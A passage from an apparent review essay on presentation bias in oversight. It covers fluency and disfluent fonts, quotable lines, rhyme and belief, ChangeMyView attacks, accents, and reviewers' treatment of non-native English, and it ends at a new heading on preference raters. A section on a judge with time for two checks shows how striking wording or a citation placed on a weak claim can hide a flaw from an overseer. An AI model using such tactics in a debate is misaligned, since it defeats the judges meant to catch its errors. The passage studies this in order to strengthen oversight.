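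*Alternative science against the corrupt elites?* (2026) reports an experiment in which pseudoscientific content made false claims about Covid-19 vaccines and genetically modified organisms more credible, though the effects were generally limited. Such content can include apparent evidence as well as technical words, so the experiment does not show how much the vocabulary contributed.

### Hard-to-read fonts and careful thinking

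Hard-to-read text might make overseers think harder, so a clumsy argument could get a closer check than a smooth one. The best-known evidence for this is an experiment that Adam Alter, Oppenheimer and two colleagues published in 2007. They gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, three maths problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Students who read the problems in a normal font got 1.90 right on average, and those who read them in a hard-to-read font got 2.45. Alter and his colleagues thought the second group had mistaken the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problems, and so had taken more care.

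*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, totaling 7,367 participants. Participants averaged 1.43 correct answers with the normal font and 1.42 with the difficult one. The 95% confidence interval for the difficult font's effect ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers to 0.05 more, so any benefit must be tiny. Only the original experiment had found a significant improvement.

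The original result came entirely from one problem, about machines making widgets. Sixteen of the 20 students with the difficult font solved it, compared with 4 of the 20 with the normal font. In another sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. If half the students with the normal font had solved it too, the overall p-value would have been 0.36 instead of 0.03. Meyer and colleagues conclude that the normal-font group was probably unlucky.

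Alter and Oppenheimer responded to an earlier failed replication by proposing that hard-to-read fonts help only people of high ability, since others could not solve the problems however long they thought. Meyer and colleagues found no benefit among Yale students or among people with high scores on a general intelligence test. They also found none among the 2,145 participants who could solve all three problems once they were told that the tempting answers were wrong. Before that hint, these participants solved an average of 2.46 problems with the normal font and 2.45 with the difficult one. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, also found no benefit at any level of skill with numbers.

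Unlike a hard-to-read font, an awkward sentence may make the reader work out what it means. The replications therefore don't rule out that awkward prose sometimes leads to closer checking, but they remove the main evidence for expecting it. People spent slightly longer on the problems in the hard-to-read font, about 53 seconds compared with 50, but didn't solve more of them. Meyer and colleagues think slower reading may help memory even though it doesn't help reasoning, and most of the memory experiments they cite found a benefit from hard-to-read fonts.

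## Which sentences get remembered, quoted and answered

Readability describes a whole text, but an overseer who finishes a long argument remembers only some of its sentences and may answer just one or two. A sentence is quotable if readers can easily remember it and repeat it out of context. As in the earlier museum example, a quotable sentence may draw engagement away from a plainer one that matters more.

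Quotable sentences are often short and simple, but shortness and simplicity are not enough. "He checked it again and it was fine" has a Flesch Reading Ease score of about 104, which is extremely easy, yet it is useless anywhere else because "he" and "it" refer to earlier sentences. "Variety prevents satiety", an old aphorism, scores about −78 because its three words have ten syllables, but it makes sense on its own. (The formula is meant for longer passages, so these scores are only rough.)

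A quotable sentence is also different from evidence that a debater can quote exactly. A judge can check a forgettable sentence like "The visitor log for 3 May has no entry after 6 p.m." against the log, but has nothing to check the aphorism "Variety prevents satiety" against. The passages that experts could reveal in Michael and colleagues' story debates were checkable evidence, even if their wording was dull.

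Making a sentence more quotable can make it harder to understand. In *Rhetorical features facilitate prosodic processing while handicapping ease of semantic comprehension*, Menninghaus, Bohrn and colleagues (2015) rewrote 30 unfamiliar German proverbs to remove the rhyme, the metre and compressed phrasing, or all of these. Their English illustration turns "East or West, home is best" into "Whether it's in the North or South, being at home is best." A group of 20 people found the versions with all these features removed easiest to understand, while a separate group of 27 rated the originals the most succinct.

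People don't always remember the sentences they like. *Intel Inside* (Hodges, Estes and Warren, 2023) examined more than 800 advertising slogans and reported several experiments. People preferred short slogans with common, abstract words, but were more likely to remember longer slogans with rarer, more concrete words. The researchers argue that difficult words make people pay closer attention. They base this partly on the 2007 experiment with hard-to-read fonts, which later studies failed to replicate, but their results for slogans don't depend on it. If the same is true of arguments, making a sentence more readable could make it less memorable.

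### Memorable lines from films

A line can become famous because of who said it and when. To separate the wording from the occasion, *You had me at hello* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Cheng and colleagues, 2012) compared lines from the scripts of about 1,000 films. The study paired each single-sentence line that IMDb users had listed as memorable with an unlisted line spoken by the same character in the same film. The unlisted line was the closest one in the script with the same number of words. This produced about 2,200 pairs, and the median distance between paired lines was five of that character's lines.

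People could often pick the memorable line in a pair without having seen the film. Six native English speakers were right 78% of the time on average, and about 11,300 people who later took an online version averaged 72%. The six said memorable lines tended to have a distinctive turn of phrase and a general theme, so the researchers looked for both in the full set of pairs.

They measured distinctiveness by how improbable a line would be in ordinary news writing. In the simplest version, the probability of a line with words w₁ to wₙ is

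P(w₁) × P(w₂) × … × P(wₙ)

where P(w) is based on how often the word w appears in a collection of news text. The line with the lower probability is the more distinctive one. By this measure, the memorable line was more distinctive in 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Measures based on sequences of two or three words gave 59% and 60%. The grammar was not unusual, though. When the researchers ran the same test on parts of speech instead of words, the memorable lines were as ordinary as the others or more so.

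A general line has few links to its original scene. The researchers counted third-person pronouns and past-tense verbs, which often refer to particular people and events, and indefinite articles and present-tense verbs, which are more common in general statements. Excluding pairs with equal counts, the memorable line had fewer third-person pronouns in 64% of pairs, fewer past-tense verbs in 58%, more indefinite articles in 57% and more present-tense verbs in 55%. "He checked it again and it was fine" lacks generality by all four measures, since it has third-person pronouns and past-tense verbs but no indefinite articles or present-tense verbs.

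These differences are modest. A classifier that combined them with a measure of similarity to advertising slogans picked the right line 64% of the time, less often than people did. Memorable lines also used words with more syllables, which lowers their Flesch score, so here too the more quotable sentence tended to be less readable.

The two lines in a pair usually make different claims. One pair, from *Jackie Brown*, consists of "Half a million dollars will always be missed" and "I know the type, trust me on this." The memorable lines may therefore have been more interesting in content as well as wording.

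### What newspapers quoted from presidential debates

Journalists covering a political debate have to choose a few sentences to quote from about a thousand. In *You are no Jack Kennedy*, Tan, Peng and Smith (2018) studied these choices by matching transcripts of US presidential, vice-presidential and primary debates to newspaper articles published in the week after each debate, from 1980 to 2016. A sentence counted as a highlight if it was among the 10% that newspapers quoted most from that debate. The researchers paired each highlight with a non-highlight of similar length that the same speaker had said within three turns of it, which gave about 14,000 pairs.

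Two hundred crowdworkers tried to guess which sentence in a pair newspapers had quoted more. They could read the surrounding sentences and earned a bonus for each correct guess, but they were right only 60% of the time. In one pair from a 2016 debate, newspapers had quoted Bernie Sanders's sentence about "the casino capitalist process" 23 times and never quoted his sentence about small businesses. Three of the five people who saw that pair chose the one about small businesses. Accuracy might have been below 60% without memory of past coverage, which 12% of the crowdworkers said they relied on.

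A classifier trained on the text reached 66%. Highlights had more negative words, more contrast words (such as "not" and "but") and more hedges than the sentences they were paired with. They were also slightly longer, which is further evidence that brevity alone doesn't make a sentence quotable. Superlatives made no clear difference.

Highlights used more indefinite articles than other sentences, as memorable film lines do, but unlike film lines they also used more ordinary vocabulary, with individual words closer to those of *The New York Times*. Even within politics, the features that marked highlights in one kind of debate often did not carry over to another, and classifiers trained on one party's primary debates usually did worse on other debates. Writers who want to be quoted and researchers who want to identify quotable sentences automatically therefore cannot rely on a single set of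 features.

Context also mattered. Highlights shared fewer words with the speaker's previous turn than other sentences did, which suggests that journalists notice a change of topic or style. Only 3% of crowdworkers gave context as a reason for their guesses.

### Rhyme and belief

People can quote a sentence without believing it. Rhyme allows a closer test of how wording affects belief, because replacing one word can remove the rhyme and leave the meaning almost unchanged. In *The Keats heuristic*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) showed 60 students 30 unfamiliar aphorisms. Each student saw each aphorism either in its original form, such as "Woes unite foes", or with a synonym replacing one of the rhyming words, such as "Woes unite enemies" or "Misfortunes unite foes".

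The students rated how accurately each aphorism described human behavior, from 1 to 9. The rhyming versions averaged 6.38, and the two sets of altered versions averaged 5.15 and 5.33. The students found all the versions about equally easy to understand. When the researchers asked whether rhyming aphorisms are more accurate than others, all 60 said no.

Some of the substitutes were clumsy, however. "Great spenders are bad lenders" became "Great spenders are bad loaners", which could seem less accurate for reasons other than the missing rhyme. To control for this, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000), in *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)*, also altered aphorisms that had never rhymed. For example, they changed "Fools live poor to die rich" to "Fools live poor to die wealthy". Those changes did not lower the accuracy ratings, but removing a rhyme did. The advantage of rhyme shrank when the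 researchers told participants to distinguish an aphorism's poetic qualities from its meaning.

A replication in Croatian found a smaller effect and did not confirm that such a warning helps. Tonković and Marković (2025), in *Bez alata nema posla. Efekt rime u izrekama*, asked 153 young adults to rate 50 little-known sayings from 1 to 7. Under ordinary instructions, sayings that rhymed averaged 5.28 in their original form and 5.04 with the rhyme removed. Another group was also told to consider only the meaning, and its averages were 5.19 and 5.10. The gap was narrower with the warning, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

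Other figures of speech may have even smaller effects. Kara-Yakoubian, Walker and colleagues (2020) tested antimetabole, which repeats words in reverse order, as in "All for one and one for all". Antimetabole is related to antithesis, which is common in prose written by language models. In four experiments, participants rated statements with this pattern 0.04 to 0.20 points more accurate than versions without it. Three of the differences were statistically significant, but all four were less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

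Rhetorical devices can also fail when a writer uses only some of them. When Menninghaus and colleagues asked people which version of a proverb would be most persuasive in a suitable context, they favored the one that combined rhyme, metre and brevity. Versions with only one or two of these features did worse than the plain version. Participants were predicting what would persuade people, and a pilot study that asked participants how persuasive they personally found the proverbs was inconclusive.

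Aphorisms are also unusually hard to check. There is no obvious way to find out whether woes unite foes, so readers have little to go on except how the sentence sounds. A judge who can look up a date or rerun a calculation has better evidence, so the rhyme experiments are most relevant to claims that an overseer cannot check or has no time to check.

### Which sentences challengers answer

The users of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, come closer to what an overseer does than film fans and journalists, who were not looking for mistakes. People post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a symbol called a delta.

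Jo, Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Attackable Sentences in Arguments*, used this forum to study which sentences people attack and which attacks change someone's mind. Commenters often copy the sentence they are answering, so the researchers matched quotations in the comments to sentences in the post. They counted a quoted sentence as attacked, because in a sample of 500 comments people almost never quoted a sentence only to agree with it. If the comment or the discussion below it earned a delta, they usually counted the attack as successful. They left out comments that quoted more than three passages, since it would be unclear which attack had changed someone's mind.

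The main analysis covered 553,635 sentences in posts that had received at least one attack. Challengers attacked 29% of these sentences and succeeded against about 7% of the ones they attacked. Individual challengers were selective. Of the comments that quoted the post, 63% quoted only one passage and another 17% quoted two.

The researchers estimated an odds ratio for each feature of a sentence. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 1 means the feature makes no difference. If a sentence has the average 29% chance of being attacked, an odds ratio of 1.34 would raise that to 35%, and one of 0.53 would lower it to 18%. In the table, "n.s." means "not statistically significant".

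| Feature of the sentence | Odds ratio for being attacked | Odds ratio for the attack succeeding |
|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | 1.34 | 1.00 (n.s.) |
| Subjective words* | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Emotionally intense words* | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| Hedging* | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Uses "we" | 1.24 | 0.98 (n.s.) |
| Makes a prediction | 1.22 | 1.02 (n.s.) |
| Asks why or how | 1.77 | 1.27 |
| Gives a definition | 1.04 (n.s.) | 1.32 |
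| Tells a personal story | 0.70 | 1.09 |
| Cites a source | 0.53 | 1.17 |

*Change in odds for an increase of one standard deviation.

Challengers were more likely to attack negative, subjective and emotionally intense sentences. Attacks on negative sentences succeeded as often as attacks on other sentences, while attacks on subjective or emotionally intense ones succeeded slightly less often.

The effects of subjective and intense words were tiny, and they reached statistical significance only because there were so many sentences. Negative sentiment had a larger effect, but sentiment depends partly on content, since a sentence about a war is likely to be negative in any wording. Jo and colleagues compared different sentences, not two versions of the same one, so their results do not isolate the effect of style.

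Citations showed the opposite pattern. They roughly halved the odds that a sentence was attacked, but attacks on sentences with citations were more likely to succeed. Personal stories showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. Perhaps challengers assume that claims with sources are sound, and so leave alone some that they should attack. But they may also attack a cited sentence only when they know the source well or have an unusually good reply. In that case, the higher success rate would come from who chose to attack, and other challengers would not do better by attacking cited sentences too. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for challengers' skill or reputation.

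Another part of the study suggests that tone matters less than content. The researchers trained a statistical model to pick the sentence in each post that challengers were most likely to attack. It was right for 47.1% of posts with all the features, 47.0% without the tone features, and 45.2% without the content features. A random choice would have been right for 35.9%. The comparison is imperfect because the content features included individual words and short phrases, some of which, such as "never", also affect tone.

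The researchers examined 156 attacks by challengers. The most common objection, at 19%, was that a sentence was true but did not support the poster's main claim. Another 18% pointed to a case the sentence had overlooked, 17% pointed to exceptions, and only 12% said the sentence was false. An overseer who checked only facts would miss most of these objections.

Readers were somewhat better than chance at finding the vulnerable sentences. Three undergraduates each read 100 posts and ranked three sentences to attack in each. In 27.8% of cases, their first choice was a sentence that a commenter had successfully attacked, compared with 18.9% for random choice and 22.3% for always choosing the longest sentence. In the remaining cases, they may still have found a real flaw that no commenter had raised.

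A delta also shows only that the poster changed their mind; it doesn't prove that the sentence was wrong. Challengers want to win the argument, whereas a debate judge is supposed to find out which side is right. A challenger might skip a serious flaw that would take too long to explain.

### A judge with time for two checks

Which claims attract attention could matter when a judge can't check them all. Suppose an argument has eight claims, one of which is fatally wrong, and a judge has time to check two. If the judge picks two at random, the chance of finding the flaw is 2/8, or 25%.

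Now suppose that two of the sound claims are quotable, and that the judge is four times as likely to pick each of them as any given plain claim. The flawed claim is one of the six plain ones. Give each plain claim a weight of 1 and each quotable one a weight of 4, for a total of 14. The judge could find the flaw on the first check, or on the second after first checking a quotable claim or another plain one:

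1/14 + (8/14 × 1/10) + (5/14 × 1/13) ≈ 0.16

The chance of finding the flaw falls from 25% to about 16%, even though the judge does just as much checking. The factor of four in this illustration is invented.

The judge's chance of finding the flaw depends on where it is. If it were in one of the quotable claims, the judge would find it 53% of the time. If it were equally likely to be in any of the eight claims, the chance would again average 25%, because the judge still checks two of them. Quotable wording is therefore most harmful when an author knows which claim is weak and makes other claims more striking. A consultant who has to defend the wrong answer may be in that position.

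The odds ratios from ChangeMyView suggest a much smaller distraction. Negative sentiment raised the chance of an attack from 29% to 35%, a factor of about 1.2. If the two striking claims had a weight of 1.2 instead of 4, the judge would still find the flaw 24% of the time. A citation lowered the chance of an attack to 18%, a factor of about 0.6. If the flawed claim had a weight of 0.6 and all the others were plain, the judge would find the flaw only 16% of the time. On these figures, adding a citation to the weak claim would hide it better than making two other claims more emotive. But a citation also adds content, and a genuine one gives the judge a good reason to check something else.

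Overseers may not choose claims the way forum users do. To measure their choices directly, researchers could write two versions of each flawed argument, with the same content but different claims made quotable, and record which claims judges look up. The record would need to include claims that judges checked and found correct, because judges may never mention these in their written reasons.

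## How reviewers treat awkward and non-native English

A reviewer who reads "In the study participated forty patients" will understand it but may still think less of the study. The odd word order takes slightly more effort to read, and the reviewer may mistake that effort for a weakness in the research. The reviewer may also guess that English is not the author's first language and expect less of such authors. This stereotype could lower the verdict even if the sentence took no extra effort to read. Reviewers may also mark a paper down because its meaning is unclear, as in the earlier example "All the samples did not pass the test", but that is not a presentation bias.

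Experiments can help separate these causes because each predicts something different. If the effort of reading causes the penalty, it should grow with the difficulty of the text and shrink as people get used to the writer's English. If a stereotype causes it, it should also apply to fluent text that readers think a foreigner wrote. If unclear meaning causes it, readers should make more mistakes about what the text says. Stereotypes about nationality matter less when a judge knows an AI system wrote an argument, but overseers also read arguments by people, as in Michael and colleagues' story debates.

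### Accents and belief

Content is easy to keep fixed in speech because people with different accents can read the same words aloud. In *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) played Americans recordings of 45 trivia statements, such as "A giraffe can go without water longer than a camel can." Three native speakers, three speakers with a mild foreign accent and three with a heavy one read the statements. Listeners might have assumed that foreigners know less, so each listener first recorded a few statements, supposedly for future participants, which showed them that the speakers were only reading what the experimenter had written.

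The listeners marked each statement on a 14-centimetre line from "definitely false" to "definitely true". The average mark was 7.59 cm for native speakers, 6.95 cm for speakers with mild accents and 6.84 cm for those with heavy accents. The gap between native and accented speakers was about 5% of the line's length.

In a second experiment, Lev-Ari and Keysar told 27 new listeners that they were studying whether people are less likely to believe speech that is hard to understand. The listeners also rated how hard each speaker was to follow. The average marks were 7.47 cm for native speakers, 7.52 cm for mild accents and 6.90 cm for heavy ones. The warning seems to have removed the penalty for a mild accent but not for a heavy one. However, the second experiment also grouped the statements by speaker, so the two experiments are not strictly comparable. Knowing the source of the difficulty was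 apparently not always enough for listeners to correct for it, whereas readers in Oppenheimer's low-toner experiment seemed to correct too much.

These results favor effort over stereotypes as the explanation, but don't rule out stereotypes. Listeners can dislike an accent even when they know the speaker is only reading aloud. With three speakers for each level of accent, the particular voices could also have affected the results.

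A stronger test would make an accent easier to understand without changing the speaker. Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari tried this in 2021. British listeners first heard short stories in either British or Polish accents, then rated trivia statements in both accents from 0 (false) to 100 (true). Those who had heard British-accented stories gave British speakers an average of 60 and Polish speakers 38. Those who had heard Polish-accented stories gave them 58 and 44. Practice with the accent narrowed the gap from 22 points to 14, as the effort explanation predicts.

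Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues repeated this experiment with the same recordings and a preregistered plan in *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments* (2024). With 216 listeners, all four averages fell between 53 and 55. Neither the speaker's accent nor practice with it made a detectable difference.

The replication casts doubt on how general the effect is, but it doesn't refute the effort explanation. Both experiments also asked listeners to write down Polish-accented sentences containing 60 content words in total. In the original, listeners without practice got 36 words right on average, and those with practice got 52. In the replication, both groups got about 50. As Barlow and colleagues point out, people who already understand an accent don't have the extra difficulty that listeners might mistake for a sign of falsehood. Their participants came from a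 paid online panel and may have heard more accents in daily life than the original participants, who were recruited through personal contacts, mailing lists and social media.

Barlow and colleagues also asked how much their listeners agreed with stereotypes about Polish migrants. Those who agreed more gave lower truth ratings to both British and Polish speakers, so the experiment gives no sign that prejudice against Poles made people doubt Polish speakers in particular.

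*Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?* (Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete, 2024) describes an Italian experiment that used many more voices, with recordings of 20 native speakers of Italian and 20 foreigners from 16 countries. Each of the 60 listeners heard only one group, which made them less likely to compare Italians with foreigners directly. On a scale from 1 to 6, statements that listeners had not heard before were rated 3.58 on average from native speakers and 3.50 from foreigners, a difference that was not statistically significant. Repeating a statement raised its rating by about 0.6 points in both groups, so accent made little difference to the illusory truth effect.

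A separate group of 109 people rated the foreign speakers less competent, less honest and less trustworthy, among other things. But these ratings did not help predict which statements the main group believed. People can apparently think poorly of a speaker without doubting what the speaker says, at least when it is trivia.

Lorenzoni and colleagues see their result as evidence against the effort explanation, assuming that foreign accents are harder to process. But their main group did not find the foreigners significantly harder to understand, so this experiment has the same limitation as the British replication. Sixty listeners in two groups may also be too few to detect a gap as small as the one from 2010.

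Stereotypes can even help a foreign speaker. In an earlier experiment by members of the same team, people read trivia statements that supposedly came from someone with a native or a foreign accent. The text was equally easy to read either way, but readers gave higher truth ratings to statements they thought came from the foreigner. Lorenzoni and colleagues suggest that readers expected a foreigner to know things they themselves did not. In speech, this leniency might cancel out any credibility a speaker loses because the accent takes effort to understand.

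Other attempts to repeat the 2010 result have also had mixed results. One experiment with Brazilian-Portuguese and Korean accents and another in Switzerland found no effect on belief, while a few others partly confirmed the original finding. Accents that listeners understand easily seem to reduce a speaker's credibility little, if at all. The evidence that speech is believed less when it is harder to understand comes largely from small experiments and one larger experiment that did not replicate.

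Awkward writing also differs from accented speech in ways that could matter. A reader can go back over a difficult sentence, which makes its meaning easier to recover. But readers may take a grammatical mistake as a sign of carelessness, which an accent is not.

### The dispute over linguistic injustice

Researchers who study academic writing use the term "linguistic injustice" for the disadvantage that scholars may face when they publish in a second language. In *Academic publishing and the myth of linguistic injustice* (2016), the applied linguist Ken Hyland argued that there was little evidence of widespread, systematic bias against these scholars.

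In a survey of 600 Hong Kong academics, more than two thirds said they were at a disadvantage to native speakers when writing for publication. But Hyland points out that people who answer such surveys may not know how much native speakers struggle too. Academic writing takes years of formal education, and he argues that academic English is nobody's first language. An experienced researcher who is not a native speaker may write it better than a native speaker who has just started a doctorate.

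He also argues that other obstacles may matter more than language. Researchers in poorer countries often lack money, equipment, access to journals and experienced colleagues to advise them. An analysis of about 15,000 submissions to the medical journal *Stroke* found that it accepted a higher share of papers from English-speaking countries, but the analysis inferred authors' English from where they lived and did not examine the writing. Differences in funding or training could have produced the gap.

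Reviewers' own comments are more direct evidence. Hyland cites Diane Belcher's 2007 analysis of reviews for the journal *English for Specific Purposes*. Of the 29 reviews, 27 commented on language or style, but language alone was never the reason for a rejection. Rejected papers by native speakers had many of the same problems.

Finally, he counted first authors in the five most-cited journals in each of six fields. Between 2000 and 2011, the share who were probably not native speakers rose from 39% to 57%. He calls the count "quick and dirty", because he inferred who was a native speaker from surnames and countries. The count also can't show whether reviewers treated these authors fairly, because submissions from countries such as China and India were growing very quickly. More papers would have been accepted even if reviewers had marked each one down for its English.

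Belcher's evidence also has a gap, because a reviewer put off by the grammar might call the contribution weak or the analysis unconvincing, leaving no sign of the real cause in the written review. Politzer-Ahles, Holliday and colleagues (2016), in *Is linguistic injustice a myth?*, replied that a lack of evidence of bias did not show that reviewing was fair, and proposed a randomised experiment. In response, Hyland (2016), in *Language myths and publishing mysteries*, stressed the need for direct evidence over speculation.

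John Flowerdew (2019), in *Linguistic disadvantage of scholars who write in English as an additional language*, objected on different grounds. He considers it self-evident that writing in a second language is an extra burden. That could be true even if reviewers were perfectly fair, since an author might need twice as long to write a paper that reviewers then treat like any other. His objection therefore leaves open whether reviewers have a presentation bias.

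Hyland worries that talk of injustice discourages authors and teaches them to look for prejudice when they should be revising. This is a reason to be careful about claiming that a bias exists, but it isn't evidence for or against one.

### Four abstracts in two kinds of English

Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali published the proposed experiment four years later, in *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing* (2020). They edited four real abstracts about speech and language research into standard academic English. To make a non-standard version of each, they had one native Chinese speaker translate it into Chinese and another translate it back. They then corrected any changes to the science and checked that the English was still noticeably non-standard. For example, "development of tone in bilingual children" became "development of the tone in bilingual child".

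The researchers avoid calling the two versions native and non-native, because many native speakers write non-standard English and many non-native speakers write standard English. They deliberately made the non-standard abstracts worse than most writing they had seen by non-native scholars, so the penalty for typical second-language writing could be smaller than the one they measured.

Scholars rated the scientific quality of each abstract on a five-point scale, from "fundamentally unacceptable" to "top level of research". They had no information about the authors. Each person was supposed to see two abstracts in standard English and two in non-standard English, with the versions swapped for a second group. A mistake in the survey gave the second group all four in standard English, so only two of the abstracts appeared in both versions.

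The sample was also much smaller than planned. The survey had 102 respondents, but the first six could not see the abstracts because of another error, and 43 more did not rate any. That left 37 people who rated all four abstracts and 16 who rated only some.

The researchers estimated the effect of non-standard English in several ways. A negative estimate means that the non-standard abstracts got lower ratings.

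| Ratings included | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings (the planned analysis, as far as the data allowed) | −1.34 | 0.048 |
| Only people who rated all four abstracts | −0.94 | 0.184 |
| Only the group that saw both kinds of English | −0.88 | 0.064 |
| Only the two abstracts that appeared in both versions | −0.72 | 0.209 |

If these estimates are in log-odds, as is usual for this kind of model, −1.34 means that a non-standard abstract had only about a quarter of a standard abstract's odds of scoring above any given point on the scale. But the estimate shrinks by almost half when the analysis includes only the same abstracts written in different English, which is the fairest comparison of wording. Even in that comparison, only one of the two abstracts clearly did better in standard English.

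The researchers prefer a further analysis that uses both groups. In the group that saw both kinds of English, the two non-standard abstracts scored lower than the two standard ones. When the other group read all four in standard English, the same two abstracts scored slightly higher than the other two, so their content probably didn't cause the lower scores. The change between the groups had a p-value of 0.033. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, and they warn against relying on p-values obtained that way. They call their results "statistically inconclusive".

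We also can't learn much from the experiment about the cause of any penalty. The raters knew nothing about the authors, but they could have guessed their backgrounds from the grammar. The researchers did not test whether people understood the two versions equally well. A reader might take "the development of the tone" to mean that the study was about one particular tone, which would be a misunderstanding rather than a bias. The researchers did ask raters how clear each abstract was, but they analyzed only the ratings of scientific quality.

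### Language editing and economists' verdicts

Feld, Lines and Ross (2023), in *Writing Matters*, ran a more complete experiment with whole papers. They offered free editing to economics PhD students in New Zealand and received 30 papers from 22 students, only four of whom were native English speakers. Two professional editors spent about six hours in total on each paper, mostly on the title, abstract and introduction. The students then checked that the meaning had not changed.

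Thirty economists, all of whom had refereed for journals, each judged five original papers and the edited versions of five others. They did not know that anyone had edited the papers, and only six guessed that the research was about writing. The researchers asked them to spend about eight minutes on each paper, but the median was 4.5 minutes.

| What the economists judged | Effect of editing | Statistically significant at 5%? |
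|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | +0.20 standard deviations | Yes |
| Chance of accepting it for a conference | +8.4 percentage points | Yes |
| Chance of publication in a good journal | +4.1 percentage points | Yes |
| Chance of rejecting it without review | −5.1 percentage points | No |
| Quality of the writing | +0.20 standard deviations | No |

Quality rose by 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10. On average, the economists put their chance of accepting an unedited paper at about 59%, and editing raised this to roughly 67%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 14 percentage points for that increase, so its size is quite uncertain. The economists were also estimating what they would do, and no real conference place depended on their answers.

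A separate group of 18 writing experts rated the writing in the edited papers 0.60 standard deviations higher. The improvement in the economists' ratings of the writing was much smaller and less certain, but their ratings of the papers' overall quality rose by 0.20 standard deviations. The economists may have responded to the better writing without fully noticing it, though the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

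The editing went well beyond grammar. One editor first improved the structure, such as by rearranging parts of the introduction, and the other then polished the sentences. Under their guideline, an abstract should give the research question, how the paper answered it and the main findings. If a student had left the main finding out of the abstract, a hurried economist could have missed it in the original but read it in the edited version. The editors were also supposed to remove unnecessary hedging, which can make the same evidence sound stronger. The two versions had nearly the same content, but some of the effect may come from the order of the information or from more confident wording.

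Editing seemed to help badly written papers more, raising their chance of conference acceptance by 11.1 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for well-written ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Feld and colleagues conclude that non-native speakers are at a disadvantage. Their experiment didn't test this directly, because it compared edited papers with unedited ones rather than authors with different first languages. Sixteen of the 30 economists who judged the papers were themselves non-native speakers, and the researchers did not report whether their judgments differed from those of the native speakers.

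It is also unclear whether the economists were making a mistake. They were asked to rate overall quality, and Feld and colleagues consider writing an important part of that. Clearer writing may also have helped the economists see what was good about the research in under five minutes. The experiment would have needed papers with known flaws, like the flawed proofs in the earlier example, to show whether editing improved their judgment or only made them more generous. It also did not record which claims the economists checked, so it measures a change in verdicts but not in engagement.

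A 1980 experiment suggests the opposite. J. Scott Armstrong rewrote the conclusions of four management papers, and academics seemed to rate the easier versions less favorably. Feld and colleagues give more weight to their own result because they used more papers, professional editors and whole papers instead of a single section. They also think academics' attitudes to plain language have changed since then. Their study is the better evidence for short reviews by economists today, but a preference for clear writing may not hold in every field.

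### How reviewers guess who wrote a paper

Reviewers may still speculate about authors' backgrounds when names are hidden. Lepp and Smith (2025), in *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, studied 76,453 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR between 2018 and 2024. One reviewer speculated that the authors were novices, were not native speakers, or had a supervisor who had not bothered to help with the writing.

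Lepp and Smith trained a language model to find sentences that praised or criticised a paper's clarity. They compared papers by the share of authors whose institutions were in countries where a university like Stanford would ask applicants for an English test. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, papers with more of these authors received lower scores, less praise for clarity and more criticism of it. This was still true after adjusting for reviewers' comments on other matters, such as accuracy and novelty. The associations were weak, with standardised coefficients below 0.05.

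Lepp and Smith describe this pattern as bias, but they cannot separate bias from real differences between papers with this data. Some of the papers may have been less clear, in which case the criticism was fair. Lepp and Smith also acknowledge that an institution's country is a rough guide to an author's first language.

Most of these gaps shrank slightly after ChatGPT became available. The coefficient linking scores to the share of authors from countries with an English requirement went from −0.042 to −0.026, and the one for authors at Chinese institutions went from −0.031 to almost zero. The changes for most other groups were not statistically significant. The comparison can't show that ChatGPT caused these changes, because it covers whole periods and does not identify which authors used the tool. Reviewers had also begun to use ChatGPT, which could have changed how they wrote about clarity.

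To find out why the gaps had not closed, Lepp interviewed 13 multilingual researchers, most of whom had reviewed for the conference, and an area chair who oversaw reviewers there. Several said they guessed an author's background from missing plurals, wrong tenses and long, clumsy sentences, and some linked that background to the quality of the research. One researcher from China said he graded papers more harshly when he thought their authors were in China, because elite universities there expect computer scientists to know English well. He avoided certain phrases in his own papers so that reviewers would not guess where he came from.

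Another interviewee said they wondered about everything else in a paper if its authors had not bothered to run it through Grammarly, a program that corrects English. This inference does not depend on nationality, so it could also lead a reviewer to mark down a careless native speaker. It is closer to Graham's argument that clumsy writing is a sign of poor thinking.

ChatGPT removed many of the grammatical mistakes that reviewers had used as clues, and some interviewees began to look for other clues. They associated words such as "delve", flowery language and repeated ideas with ChatGPT, which they associated in turn with non-native authors. One took concise writing with specialist jargon as a sign of a native speaker or an experienced researcher. Another reviewer summed up the authors' position as "damned if you do! Damned if you don't!" and admitted that both grammatical errors and an AI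 style lowered her trust.

Authors responded by editing out the new clues. One said that "you cannot sound like GPT", so authors who used the tool to fix their grammar then had to hide that they had used it. The interviewees also said it had become harder to guess an author's background, which may be why the gaps in the review data narrowed slightly.

Fourteen volunteers cannot show how common these habits are, and the reasons reviewers give may not be what changes their scores. The interviews do show how a stereotype can survive better grammar, since a reviewer can attach it to a new feature of the text. An experiment that only corrects grammatical errors could therefore miss part of the penalty, or replace it with a different one if the corrected version sounds like AI.

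Awkward English can also weaken a reviewer's influence. One interviewee said that when a review of their paper was in "super broken English", they felt they had a better chance of persuading the area chair to ignore it. They took the language as a sign that the reviewer had made little effort, and expected a review that sounded like ChatGPT to be just as easy to dismiss.

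## What preference raters reward in AI responses

In most preference data, longer responses get better ratings. It is less clear whether raters prefer the length itself or the extra content that usually comes with it.

### Length and formatting in the PRISM data

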